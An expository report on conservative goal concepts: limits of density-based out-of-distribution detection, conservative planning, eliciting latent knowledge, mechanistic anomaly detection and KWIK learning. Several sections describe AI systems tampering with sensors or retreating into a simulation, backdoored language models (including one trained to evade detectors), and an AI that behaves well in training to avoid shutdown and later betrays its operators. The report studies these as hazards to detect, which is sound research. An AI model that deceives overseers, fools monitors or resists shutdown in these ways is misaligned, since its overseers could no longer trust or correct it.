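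The best OOD score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x). Generative models seem more promising because they estimate the density of the training data, p_id(x), directly and need no class labels, but that density is only half of the ratio. Li and colleagues give an example with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs are centred on 0 and OOD inputs on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs scores x by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A terrible model, centred far to the left, gives higher scores to larger values of x and reaches 92%. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2 instead, the perfect model would still get 86%, but the terrible one would get 8%. Which model detects OOD inputs better therefore depends on facts about those inputs that are not in the familiar data.

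The same effect appeared in real features. A density model of ImageNet features got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD as the researchers deliberately made it fit the familiar data less well. A modern image generator was also tested as a novelty detector, using how well it could remove noise from a picture as the score. It failed badly on Textures because it often restored those pictures accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

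### Why a perfect density model does not settle it

One might hope that these failures come from imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh show that they would persist with a perfect one. Infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution, and density picks out one of them only after somebody has chosen how to describe the inputs. Suppose f is an invertible change of description, such as converting a photograph to another file format without losing anything. It changes the density by

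p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) · |det ∂f/∂x|⁻¹,

where Z = f(X) and the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. The outcome behind x is the same in both descriptions, so Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and computing power, a sound method should flag the same outcomes in both. Density scores do not meet this requirement.

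In one dimension the determinant is just the slope f′(x). Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, the share of inputs at or below x. Its slope is the density itself, so if F is used as the new description,

p_Z(F(x)) = p_X(x)/F′(x) = p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1.

Every input now has the same density, and a density score cannot rank any of them as more unusual than another.

For example, let x be how full a burrito is, from 0 to 1, and suppose x has probability density 2x, so that most burritos are fairly full. Then the cumulative distribution function is F(x) = x². A cook could equally well record x, x² or x⁴, since each number determines the other two.

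| Recorded number | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | The 5% of burritos with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | Emptiest: x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | No such group |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | Fullest: x above 0.97 |

A perfect density model would flag the emptiest burritos in the first row and the fullest in the last, although both rows describe the same burritos with the same information. More generally, Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible description in which the density of every input equals that score. The problem remains even if the description must follow a standard distribution, as it does in some learned representations. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change can swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

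A common alternative to density is typicality. In a bell curve with 1,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but almost all samples lie about 32 units away from it, so a typicality test would flag the centre. Li and colleagues reply that this result depends on measuring distance from the centre. The average of the 1,000 coordinates is close to 0 for nearly all samples and exactly 0 at the centre, so a test based on that average would treat the centre as typical.

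The problem can arise even if nobody records fullness to the fourth power. Le Lan and Dinh admit that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector, but they point out that ordinary inputs also result from choices made for other purposes, such as how a manufacturer tuned a camera sensor. In one of their examples, almost all of an image's pixels are near-black and a few are white. The near-black pixels are spread over many shades and the white ones over very few, so both have the same density. A perfect density model passes the white pixels and flags a particular dark grey. The formula applies only to continuous inputs, but they note that similar problems arise with text, where probabilities depend on how one divides the text into units.

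### From unfamiliar inputs to unacceptable outcomes

These results are about detecting OOD inputs, whereas a novelty boundary has to flag outcomes outside the intended goal. A score can fail at the first task and succeed at the second. For example, a burrito score based entirely on a good test for poison would be useless for telling one kitchen's burritos from another's, but it would be an excellent boundary if poison were the only danger. Similarly, confusing dogs with cats matters only if the people who set the goal would accept one and not the other. The cause of that confusion still applies to goals, though. A system that learned from wholesome burritos and other harmless objects did not need features that reveal poison, so distance in the features it does have may not reveal poison either.

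Even perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection would not be enough, because it solves a different problem. Suppose a system learned from one kitchen's burritos and now receives some from a second kitchen, and one in a thousand burritos from each kitchen is poisoned. A perfect detector flags every burrito from the second kitchen and none from the first, so its flags contain no information about poison. Marking the goal's boundary requires P(w ∉ G | x), the probability that the outcome behind x lies outside the goal. This probability can't be calculated from p_ood(x) and p_id(x), because neither density depends on G.

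Guérin and colleagues measured a related gap, between OOD inputs and inputs that a classifier gets wrong. They knew which of their test images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector, which they tested on 27 OOD collections with two networks each. When the OOD images all belonged to new classes, which the classifier was bound to mislabel, the detector still missed over 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because the classifier also mislabeled some familiar images. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or pixelated, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct labels. In one example, a moderate increase in brightness lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all of those images as OOD would discard about four correct labels for every error caught.

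Someone also has to decide what should count as a different distribution. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the animals are dogs, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, and a model that tracks breeds will score almost any dog as far more novel than any cat. If the user wants to detect other animals, the model should only distinguish dogs from cats. They conclude that the user has to define what is out of distribution, and that the right representation keeps the differences that matter to that definition and ideally nothing else. For a goal, those differences are the relevant features, so somebody has to know them in advance.

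### Supplying the missing knowledge

Le Lan and Dinh recommend continuing to use anomaly detection but stating prior knowledge explicitly, for example by dividing the density of the training data by a background density that describes how anomalies might be distributed. A change of description multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Somebody has to guess what anomalies are like, but a plain density score also involves a guess. It assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever numbers make up the inputs, which people hardly ever believe. An explicit guess can at least be broad. A background of burritos containing all sorts of foreign substances might cover a poison that nobody had listed, provided that the inputs include a chemical measurement that responds to it.

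Some theoretical work supports optimism about OOD detection itself. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that earlier theory was much more pessimistic than practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data has to suffice for every case in a family, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary from case to case. They show that several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable, and they give algorithms for them. But with a non-uniform guarantee, practitioners may not know in advance how many examples are enough.

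Broad pretraining can supply prior knowledge without anyone having to write it down. A model trained on a huge variety of images is likely to have features that distinguish dogs from cats, even if its current user only cares about cats and trucks. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took such models as they were and fitted detectors to their features, using familiar inputs without class labels. One detector was a plain Mahalanobis distance from the average of all familiar inputs. These are its AUROCs with three sizes of the vision model DINOv3:

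| Familiar images | OOD images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes | NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

All three rows pair familiar classes with similar but unseen ones, which is the hard case for detectors. A more elaborate detector did about as well with the large model. On the two ImageNet tests, the average difference between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small model to 0.5 with the large one. On one language benchmark, the plain distance result rose from 79.1% with the older model BERT to 90.3% with the largest Qwen3 model tested. On another, the result was already 96.5% with BERT and was 95.1% with the Qwen3 model.

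This is a good answer to the dog experiment, and it weakens the claim that OOD detection is hopeless without OOD examples. Li and colleagues had anticipated part of it when they observed that detection improves sharply if pretraining includes images similar to the OOD ones, as pretraining on internet images often does. That is an advantage for most practical purposes, but it helps less with outcomes nobody has photographed, such as tiny molecular smiley faces.

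### Predicting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues would rather change the target. Let f(x) be the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and a monitor should flag exactly the inputs outside D_f, however familiar they look. This target differs from one model to another, as it should, since a better model needs fewer warnings. It is also easy to test on any labelled data, and the test can change which monitor looks best. In their experiments with six monitors, one that was clearly the most cautious at catching errors did not stand out when the task was to detect OOD inputs.

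Others have reached similar conclusions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects to tests that include only new classes, because classifiers also fail when the images change but the correct label stays the same. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods tuned for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection generally do worse at detecting a model's failures.

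Novelty and confidence scores can work together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the input passes both a novelty threshold and a confidence threshold. They averaged the error rate among accepted answers across the full range of thresholds, counting every accepted OOD input as an error. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, adding the best novelty score to a confidence score reduced this average by about 15% when the OOD images were very different from the familiar ones, but by only about 3% when they were similar and so harder to tell apart.

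*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) suggests checking an aircraft vision model's internal representation and discarding a prediction if the representation lacks the meaningful features on which the model's predictions have been shown to rely. An image could look normal and still fail this check. The equivalent for burritos would catch a case where the system outputs "burrito" without having detected a tortilla or a filling, but it would pass the burrito with ricin, which has both.

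For goals, predicting errors is the right target if f and Ω are chosen well. If f only names the dish, "burrito" is a correct answer for a poisoned one. So f should be the system's learned test of whether an outcome is acceptable, and Ω should be the verdict of the people who gave the goal. The dangerous cases are then those that f accepts and Ω rejects. But changing the target does not add information. Guérin and colleagues emphasize that monitors for errors and for OOD inputs are built in the same way, by fitting a boundary around the training data. Their one improvement to the fitting is to leave out training examples that the model gets wrong, which raised the share of errors caught by one monitor from 75% to 77%. If no training example is poisoned, there are no errors about poison to leave out, and the monitor can't learn about poison from the training data.

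The change of target makes it possible to count how many poisoned burritos the monitor passed, by sending a few thousand burritos to a laboratory. That number can't be worked out from the monitor's AUROC for telling one kitchen from another, even if the AUROC is excellent.

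## The case for judging outcomes, plans and reasons instead of inputs

Yudkowsky thinks a conservative goal concept should enclose burritos in the environment, as the system models them, rather than the images they produce, because a poisoned burrito can look just like a safe one. In the smiling-faces example, such a concept might cover only smiles on the faces of real people who feel pleasure. It would then exclude tiny molecular smiley faces, as well as pictures of smiles, however closely the pixels matched.

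The score now applies to the system's estimate of the outcome w instead of the input X(w). That estimate comes from a world model, the system's internal model of the state of the world and how actions change it. If the image is the only evidence, a world model does not help. But an agent that cooks a burrito usually has other evidence, since it chose the ingredients. If one of them was ricin, the agent's world model can predict that the burrito is poisoned even though it looks normal on camera.

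### Plans that resemble approved plans

Yudkowsky extends the idea from outcomes to plans. A conservative planner prefers steps that resemble those in plans people have already approved. To make a burrito, it buys ingredients from a shop and cooks them instead of building nanomachines to assemble one. In his other example, an agent in a game sees human players running around and then has to move a box to the end of a room. Its plan is conservative if it can fly but moves the box along the ground because the players stayed on the ground.

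The agent can look for a plan with few or no unusual steps, or it can choose a plan on other grounds and flag the unusual steps for a person to check. Flagging is useful when no ordinary plan is as good, for instance if using the nanomachines would have fewer side effects than using any kitchen. Yudkowsky intends the check for unusual steps as a backup in case another safeguard has a loophole, not as a way to severely limit the agent. If a limit on side effects permits a plan to turn all available matter into pink cars, the plan will probably include taking stars apart for materials, and no approved plan has a step like that.

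A person can check a plan before anything happens, which is an advantage over scoring camera images. But irrelevant features also affect the distance between plans. A plan that involves flying may count as unusual even if flying is safe in the game. The distance also depends on how finely the steps are described, because adding poison to a burrito is the same as adding salt at the level of arm movements.

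Ordinary plans can also be terrible. Yudkowsky says that a conservative planner with the goal of producing smiles might use existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. That is closer to what people want than molecular smiley faces, but it is still a disaster, even though every step has plenty of precedent. He presents conservatism as one component of a safe system, and this example shows why it could not be the only one.

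### Real sandwiches and simulated ones

Taylor and colleagues work out in more detail how a system could aim at a state of the world instead of at sensor readings. The task is to get a sandwich into a room that contains a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. To set the goal, someone puts a real sandwich in the room, and the system notes which state its world model is in. Call that state S₀. A function φ then summarizes any state S as a short list of numbers, and the system tries to maximize

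U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(S₀)‖.

This is a distance-based novelty score with the sign reversed, computed on a modelled state instead of an input. Whether it works depends on φ, which has to deal with three states:

| State | Situation | Readings now | Readings after moving the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A real sandwich is in the room | Sandwich | Sandwich |
| B | A printed picture is in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight is on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button | Sandwich | A sheet of paper |
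| C | The system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a simulation | Sandwich | Sandwich |

A score based on current readings can't separate any of them. Taylor and colleagues suggest choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts what the system would observe later, whatever it did next. Moving the camera would expose the picture, so A and B lead to different observations, and a φ that predicts well has to assign them different values. B would then be far from S₀ and have a lower U than A.

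This method fails for state C because the simulation, which researchers call a delusion box, can respond to any action with exactly the observations that would have followed from A. A φ selected for predicting observations therefore need not separate C from A. Taylor and colleagues admit that a system is unlikely to set up such a simulation when making a sandwich is easier, but they think it more likely to do so when the real task is very difficult.

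Their proposed repair looks at the past. Let C⁻ be the state just before the system is fully inside the simulation. It could still back out and see that the table is empty, so C⁻ predicts different observations from A, and φ(C⁻) should be far from φ(A). Now allow only "slow" features, which change little from one moment to the next. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(C) − φ(A)‖ ≥ ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(A)‖ − ‖φ(C⁻) − φ(C)‖.

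If C⁻ is 10 units from A, and φ can move by at most 1 unit per moment, then C is at least 9 units from A, and entering the simulation is no longer worthwhile.

They say only that the approach seems worth exploring, and it has some problems. If φ can move by only 1 unit per moment, then the state just before someone puts a real sandwich on the table must also be within 1 unit of A, so φ hardly changes when the sandwich arrives. A system could also close off its way out of the simulation gradually, so that φ drifts to φ(A) without jumping. Nuisance features are a problem here as well. If the room has a window, a φ that predicts observations well will encode the weather, and a real sandwich on a rainy day could end up further from S₀ than a picture of one on a sunny day.

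### A diamond in a vault

The best-known version of this problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI protects a diamond in a vault full of devices too complicated for people to operate. The AI is built around a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show next, given the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions keep thieves out, but others might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

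More cameras would make this harder, and Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors, but they are reluctant to rely on them for two reasons. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all the sensors at once. And if people have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system, they are already in a dangerous position.

The example also gives some reason for hope, because a predictor must take tampering into account to predict correctly what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it. The predictor therefore contains the information missing from the video, and the problem is how to extract it.

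The obvious way is to train an extra part of the model, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can supply reliable answers only in situations they understand, and two very different reporters would fit all of those answers. A "direct translator" answers from the predictor's internal representation of the situation, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is when a correct answer matters most. If the people supplying the answers ever make a mistake, training will even favour the human simulator, since it reproduces the mistake.

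### Flagging unusual reasons

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge). Researchers would first collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They would then look inside the model for an explanation of why it predicts a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

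Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, and the model may predict this correctly. The usual explanation for an unchanged picture is that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. That explanation fails here because the picture stayed the same only because the robber deliberately matched it.

Unlike novelty detection, which flags unusual inputs, this approach flags unusual processing. ARC points out that a model may process an innocuous-looking input abnormally or a very strange input normally. In principle, the detector could therefore catch a poisoned burrito that looks ordinary and pass a safe one under purple light.

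In practice a model will have many reasons for predicting a diamond. In the simplest version, these reasons are separate, and reason k accounts for a share p_k of the training cases. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people who prepare the training data carefully may be confident that the bad ones account for less than a small share ε. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could then be the full set of good ones. For a new case, the detector calculates how much of the prediction each of these sets explains and takes the lowest figure.

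For example, suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in 97% of training cases, a lock stopped the thief in 2.8%, and an alarm scared the thief away in 0.2%. Let ε be 0.5%. A set without the alarm covers 99.8% of cases, so it could be the full set of good reasons. If only the alarm saves the diamond in a new case, that set explains none of the prediction, so the detector flags the case. A set without the lock covers only 97.2%, so every permitted set includes the lock, and the detector passes a case in which the lock stopped the thief.

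In this simple version, the detector flags cases that depend on reasons rarer than ε, so it is in effect a novelty detector for reasons. It wrongly flags cases where the rare reason is harmless, as in the alarm example. ARC considers such errors mild and suggests making ε smaller, or having the AI choose plans that work for roughly the same mix of reasons as in training.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody can yet produce the explanations. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of an explanation. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, its executive director, estimates a roughly 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that explaining what a neural network does is about as tractable as training it. He still expects explanations to help define goals by the causes of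 what sensors show, but says ARC has spent little time on that recently because it may not be able to find explanations at all.

### Tests on "quirky" models

Because they lack explanations, experimenters have used a substitute, usually a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test that became common. It used language models trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentioned Bob. The detector was a Mahalanobis distance fitted to the models' activations on Alice's easy questions, and it had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. EleutherAI, the research group that ran the experiment, reported an average AUROC of 95%. It also noticed that a detector could get a perfect score by checking which name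 was in the prompt.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic, geography, science and questions about the meaning of short texts. The detectors learned from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names, and were tested on the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. Every test question was unfamiliar in some way, but the faulty rule applied only to those with Bob-like names. With one exception, the extra names made detection worse or did not improve it, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly relied on a nuisance feature.

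They tried many detectors. Some measured how far activations were from the trusted ones, using the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point is in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network influenced the answer, which is closer to a reason. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which redescribe activations as a small number of active features, a probe trained to recognize misconceptions, and a check on whether rephrasing the question changed the answer. These are AUROCs for the local outlier factor, applied to activations and to attributions:

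| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Multiplication | 99.3% | 90.0% | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| Populations of cities | 98.7% | 90.9% | 58.1% | 47.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 51.3% | 95.7% | n/a | n/a |
| Sentiment of a text | 65.8% | 43.2% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

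(Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the fourth task, so there was nothing to detect.)

Detection was excellent in arithmetic, but no detector worked for every task and model. Averaged over all tasks, the local outlier factor on activations reached 84.6% with Mistral and 76.2% with Llama. Llama's average somewhat understates the detector's performance because it includes three tasks on which Llama never learned the faulty rule. Without them, it rises to about 84%. But Llama did learn the rule for city populations, and every detector performed close to chance on that task. The misconception probe averaged 64% with Mistral, and rephrasing averaged only 51%.

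Many of the detectors were nearly interchangeable. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for one of the autoencoder scores, but at only 0.60 with those for an attribution detector. The results therefore depended little on the formula, but sometimes differed greatly when the detector measured something else, as the fourth row of the table shows.

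Detection improved when the detector could also use the unlabelled test questions as a group. The best such method averaged 93.6% with Mistral and 79.1% with Llama. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a situation in which people can tolerate some failures, collect them and learn from them. This approach would not help when a detector has to catch the first failure, as with a poisoned burrito.

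Two of the results also show that an unusual reason is different from a bad outcome. Bob's rule often gives the right answer. With the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, AUROC was 84.1% on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 80.7% where they disagreed. The detector was about as good at flagging Bob when he was right as when he was wrong. It was meant to do this, but someone who only wanted correct answers would call the flags on his right answers false alarms. In modular addition, the same detector separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.9%, even though the name hardly affected Mistral's answers.

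EleutherAI called its results discouraging in *MAD research update 2* and gave further work a lower priority. It concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect. The failure may lie more in using activation distance as a substitute than in the idea of detecting anomalous mechanisms. In his talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC said that some directions in a network's activations may influence its behaviour much more than others, a difference that plain distance ignores. ARC hopes to look for outliers only in features that causally explain why the model performs well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that current tools show which features are active but not which mechanisms are, since the mechanisms are in the network's parameters.

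### Comparing cases through the parameters

A newer method does work through the parameters. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a trained network's parameters. After each change, they record how strongly the network still supports its original output on the new input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the network labels two pictures "airplane" because of their wings, a change that weakens its wing detector should affect both. If it labels a third picture "airplane" because of a checkerboard pattern that somebody secretly trained it to respond to, different changes should affect that picture. The score is the average correlation between the results for the new input and those for the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

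They tested it mainly on such planted triggers, known as backdoors. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The method detected those cases with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 55% for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. On a model trained to evade detectors like the Mahalanobis distance, the method reached 100%, compared with 66% for the Mahalanobis distance.

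These figures are impressive, but the task is easier than the vault problem in one respect, because the hostile reply was always the same sentence and a simple text filter would have caught it. The vault problem is hard because the video looks normal. The image tests are a better match, since a backdoor there produces an ordinary label for the wrong reason. On a 0-to-1 scale that rewards blocking attacks and penalizes lost accuracy, the method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method.

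On a small language model, the method takes about 12 seconds per input, while activation-based detectors take a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to double-check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. The method also responds to ordinary novelty. When they showed photographs of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed a separate group, far from the other inputs. A new mechanism may therefore reflect only a new subject in the input.

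### Good new reasons and bad old ones

ARC sees this as a serious problem for its own proposal. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, but a thief arrives later and the AI stops the theft with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never came up in training, so the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. Novelty scores had the same problem with the first burrito that contained mango.

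Christiano gives three replies. The first is that an AI restricted to the usual reasons could still do things no person could, as long as the mechanism that puts the diamond on camera stayed the same. The second is that for some purposes it is enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them. The third, which he considers most important, is that a second sensor can help show which new reasons are acceptable.

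Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In training, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A clever new defence also keeps the diamond safe, so both readings are normal for the same reason as in training. Tampering produces the readings in some other way. The detector should therefore check whether the readings are normal because the diamond is safe, and ignore how it was kept safe.

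This improves on measuring distance because it gives a principled way to decide which differences to ignore. ARC has mostly set the approach aside until it has a working notion of explanation. The approach also ignores too much if people care about anything besides the diamond. If a defence floods the vault and drowns a guard, the explanation still passes through "the diamond is safe", just as it does for a good lock. For burritos, the common cause of a normal picture and a normal weight is a normal-looking burrito, whether or not it is poisoned, so somebody would have to add a sensor that responds to poison.

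The same goes for the world model. If it only has to predict photographs and weights, it doesn't need a variable that represents poison. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that classifiers that track their own uncertainty need the right variables, and they call this quite difficult in practice. Proponents can answer that harder prediction tasks make the model represent more variables. A system that also has to predict whether people fall ill after lunch would do better if it represented poison, much as the predictor in the vault has to represent tampering. That is a good answer for harms that show up in the data, but it does not cover a poison that takes twenty years to act.

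A bad reason that was already common in training will look normal. If tampering accounted for 1% of the training cases in the earlier example, with ε at 0.5%, every permitted set of reasons would include it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) therefore assumes a trusted set with no tampering in it. A few mistakes may be tolerable, since performance in the tests by Keenan and colleagues declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger as the attacks. But they stress that people must be able to trust the mechanisms behind these examples, not just the outputs, and such a set may be hard to obtain.

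That is especially hard with an AI that behaves well in training only because it expects to be shut down otherwise. The same motive produces all its good outputs in training and could also lead it to turn on its operators later. ARC hopes to detect the change anyway, because the mechanism behind the AI's answers would be different. During training, the answers vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to be honest stays fixed. Later, they vary with what it would gain by lying. People could then shut the system down and retrain it on the case where they detected the change, although Christiano concedes that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations.

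Whether this works depends on how finely the detector divides up reasons. If "it served the AI's aims" counts as one reason, the betrayal has a familiar reason and the detector won't flag it. If every new line of reasoning counts as a new reason, the detector will flag both the betrayal and every clever defence of the diamond. The training cases are consistent with either way of dividing up reasons.

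## The case for detecting ambiguity instead of novelty

When two rules fit the training data equally well, a system could flag the cases they classify differently and ask which rule people meant. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of finding these ambiguous cases inductive ambiguity identification, and they introduce it with an old parable.

In a story that probably never happened, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. The photographers had taken all the pictures of Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the pictures of US tanks on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call the story apocryphal in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, and in their version the network has to distinguish forests with tanks from forests without. But the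 computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. People had made microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier recognized the bugs by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

In the parable, type and brightness always went together, so a rule about either fits every training picture. Here are the two rules' verdicts on four new pictures:

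| Picture | Rule about type | Rule about brightness | Ambiguous? | Novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in a sunny field | Soviet | Soviet | No | No |
| Soviet tank on a sunny beach | Soviet | Soviet | No | Yes |
| US tank in a sunny field | US | Soviet | Yes | Only the combination |
| US tank on a sunny beach | US | Soviet | Yes | Yes |

The beach makes a picture novel without making it ambiguous. The US tank in a sunny field is ambiguous, although US tanks and sunny fields are both familiar. An ambiguous picture must be new in some way, because an exact copy of a training picture already has a label, but a novelty score can easily miss what is new. A Mahalanobis distance computed from type and brightness alone would flag the US tank in sunlight, because the two features always varied together in training. But a network that had learned only brightness might have no feature for type,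 and then the US tank in sunlight would score like any Soviet tank.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes an agent that travels along roads, each represented by three numbers. The cost of a road is a weighted sum of its numbers, with weights the agent doesn't know. After observing costs of 3 for [1, 1, 1] and 1 for [1, 0, 0], the agent can work out that [0, 1, 1] costs 3 − 1 = 2 without traveling it. By the same reasoning, [0, 10, 10] would cost 20, although it is far from both familiar roads. The cost of [0, 0, 1] remains unknown, although it is much closer to them. A distance score would therefore flag [0, 10, 10] before [0, 0, 1], even though the agent can work out the cost of [0, 10, 10] and not that of [0, 0, 1].

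### Answering only when the rules agree

Li, Littman and Walsh call their framework KWIK, for "knows what it knows". In the simplest version, the learner starts with a finite list of rules that fit the training data. It then handles each new input in four steps:

1. Work out the verdict of every rule on the list.
2. If the verdicts are all the same, give that verdict.
3. If they differ, answer "I don't know" (written ⊥) and get the correct verdict from a person.
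4. Delete every rule that gave a different verdict.

The number game from the start of this report had four candidate rules: all odd numbers, odd numbers between 3 and 19, primes between 3 and 19, and only 3, 5, 13 and 19. Suppose the person is thinking of the primes between 3 and 19.

| Input | Verdicts of the remaining rules | What the learner does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 no | Answers no | 4 |
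| 7 | 3 yes, 1 no | Asks, and the person says yes | 3 |
| 9 | 2 yes, 1 no | Asks, and the person says no | 1 |
| 21 | 1 no | Answers no | 1 |

Every question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with |H| rules asks at most |H| − 1 questions. Here the limit is three, and the learner would have reached it if the person had been thinking of all odd numbers.

If the correct rule is on the list and the person's answers are right, the learner never gives a wrong verdict. Right answers never eliminate the correct rule, so whenever the remaining rules agree, they agree with it. This holds for any inputs, even ones that an opponent chooses or that depend on what the learner did before. Most guarantees in machine learning assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Taylor and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if, for example, the Soviets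 learn about the tank classifier and start disguising their tanks.

The number of questions depends on the list. In another example from Li, Littman and Walsh, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 customers there are over a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so 379 questions are enough. Noisy answers cost more. To learn a single probability to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, their method uses

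(1/(2ε²)) · ln(2/δ)

answers. That is about 1,060 answers for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence.

Some simple kinds of rule need far more examples. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that a learner looking for the one positive case among 2ⁿ may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it is sure. If a kitchen has 20 optional ingredients and exactly one combination of them is deadly, the learner may have to ask about 1,048,575 combinations. A learner allowed to make mistakes could assume that every combination is safe and make only one mistake, which would kill someone.

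Taylor and colleagues say that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. They also call it a strong assumption that the correct rule is in the set. In a talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said that the actual universe won't be among a learner's hypotheses, since those have to fit inside the learner. One variant of KWIK drops part of the assumption, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

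### Conservative concepts as the cases all the rules accept

Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could be the set of unambiguously positive cases. In the number game, the four rules agree only on 3, 5, 13 and 19. One of the rules allows only those four numbers. If we leave it out because it just lists the examples, the other three agree on the seven primes from 3 to 19. That is a reasonable conservative concept, and we got it without measuring how far any number is from the examples.

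But someone had to choose the list of plausible rules. If the list contains only the simplest rule, every odd number is unambiguously positive, including 9^999. If it contains every conceivable rule, then for any rule that accepts an unseen number, the list also contains one that differs only in rejecting that number. Every unseen number is then ambiguous, and the learner has to query everything except exact repeats. Whoever chooses the rules therefore has to decide how to weigh simplicity against narrowness.

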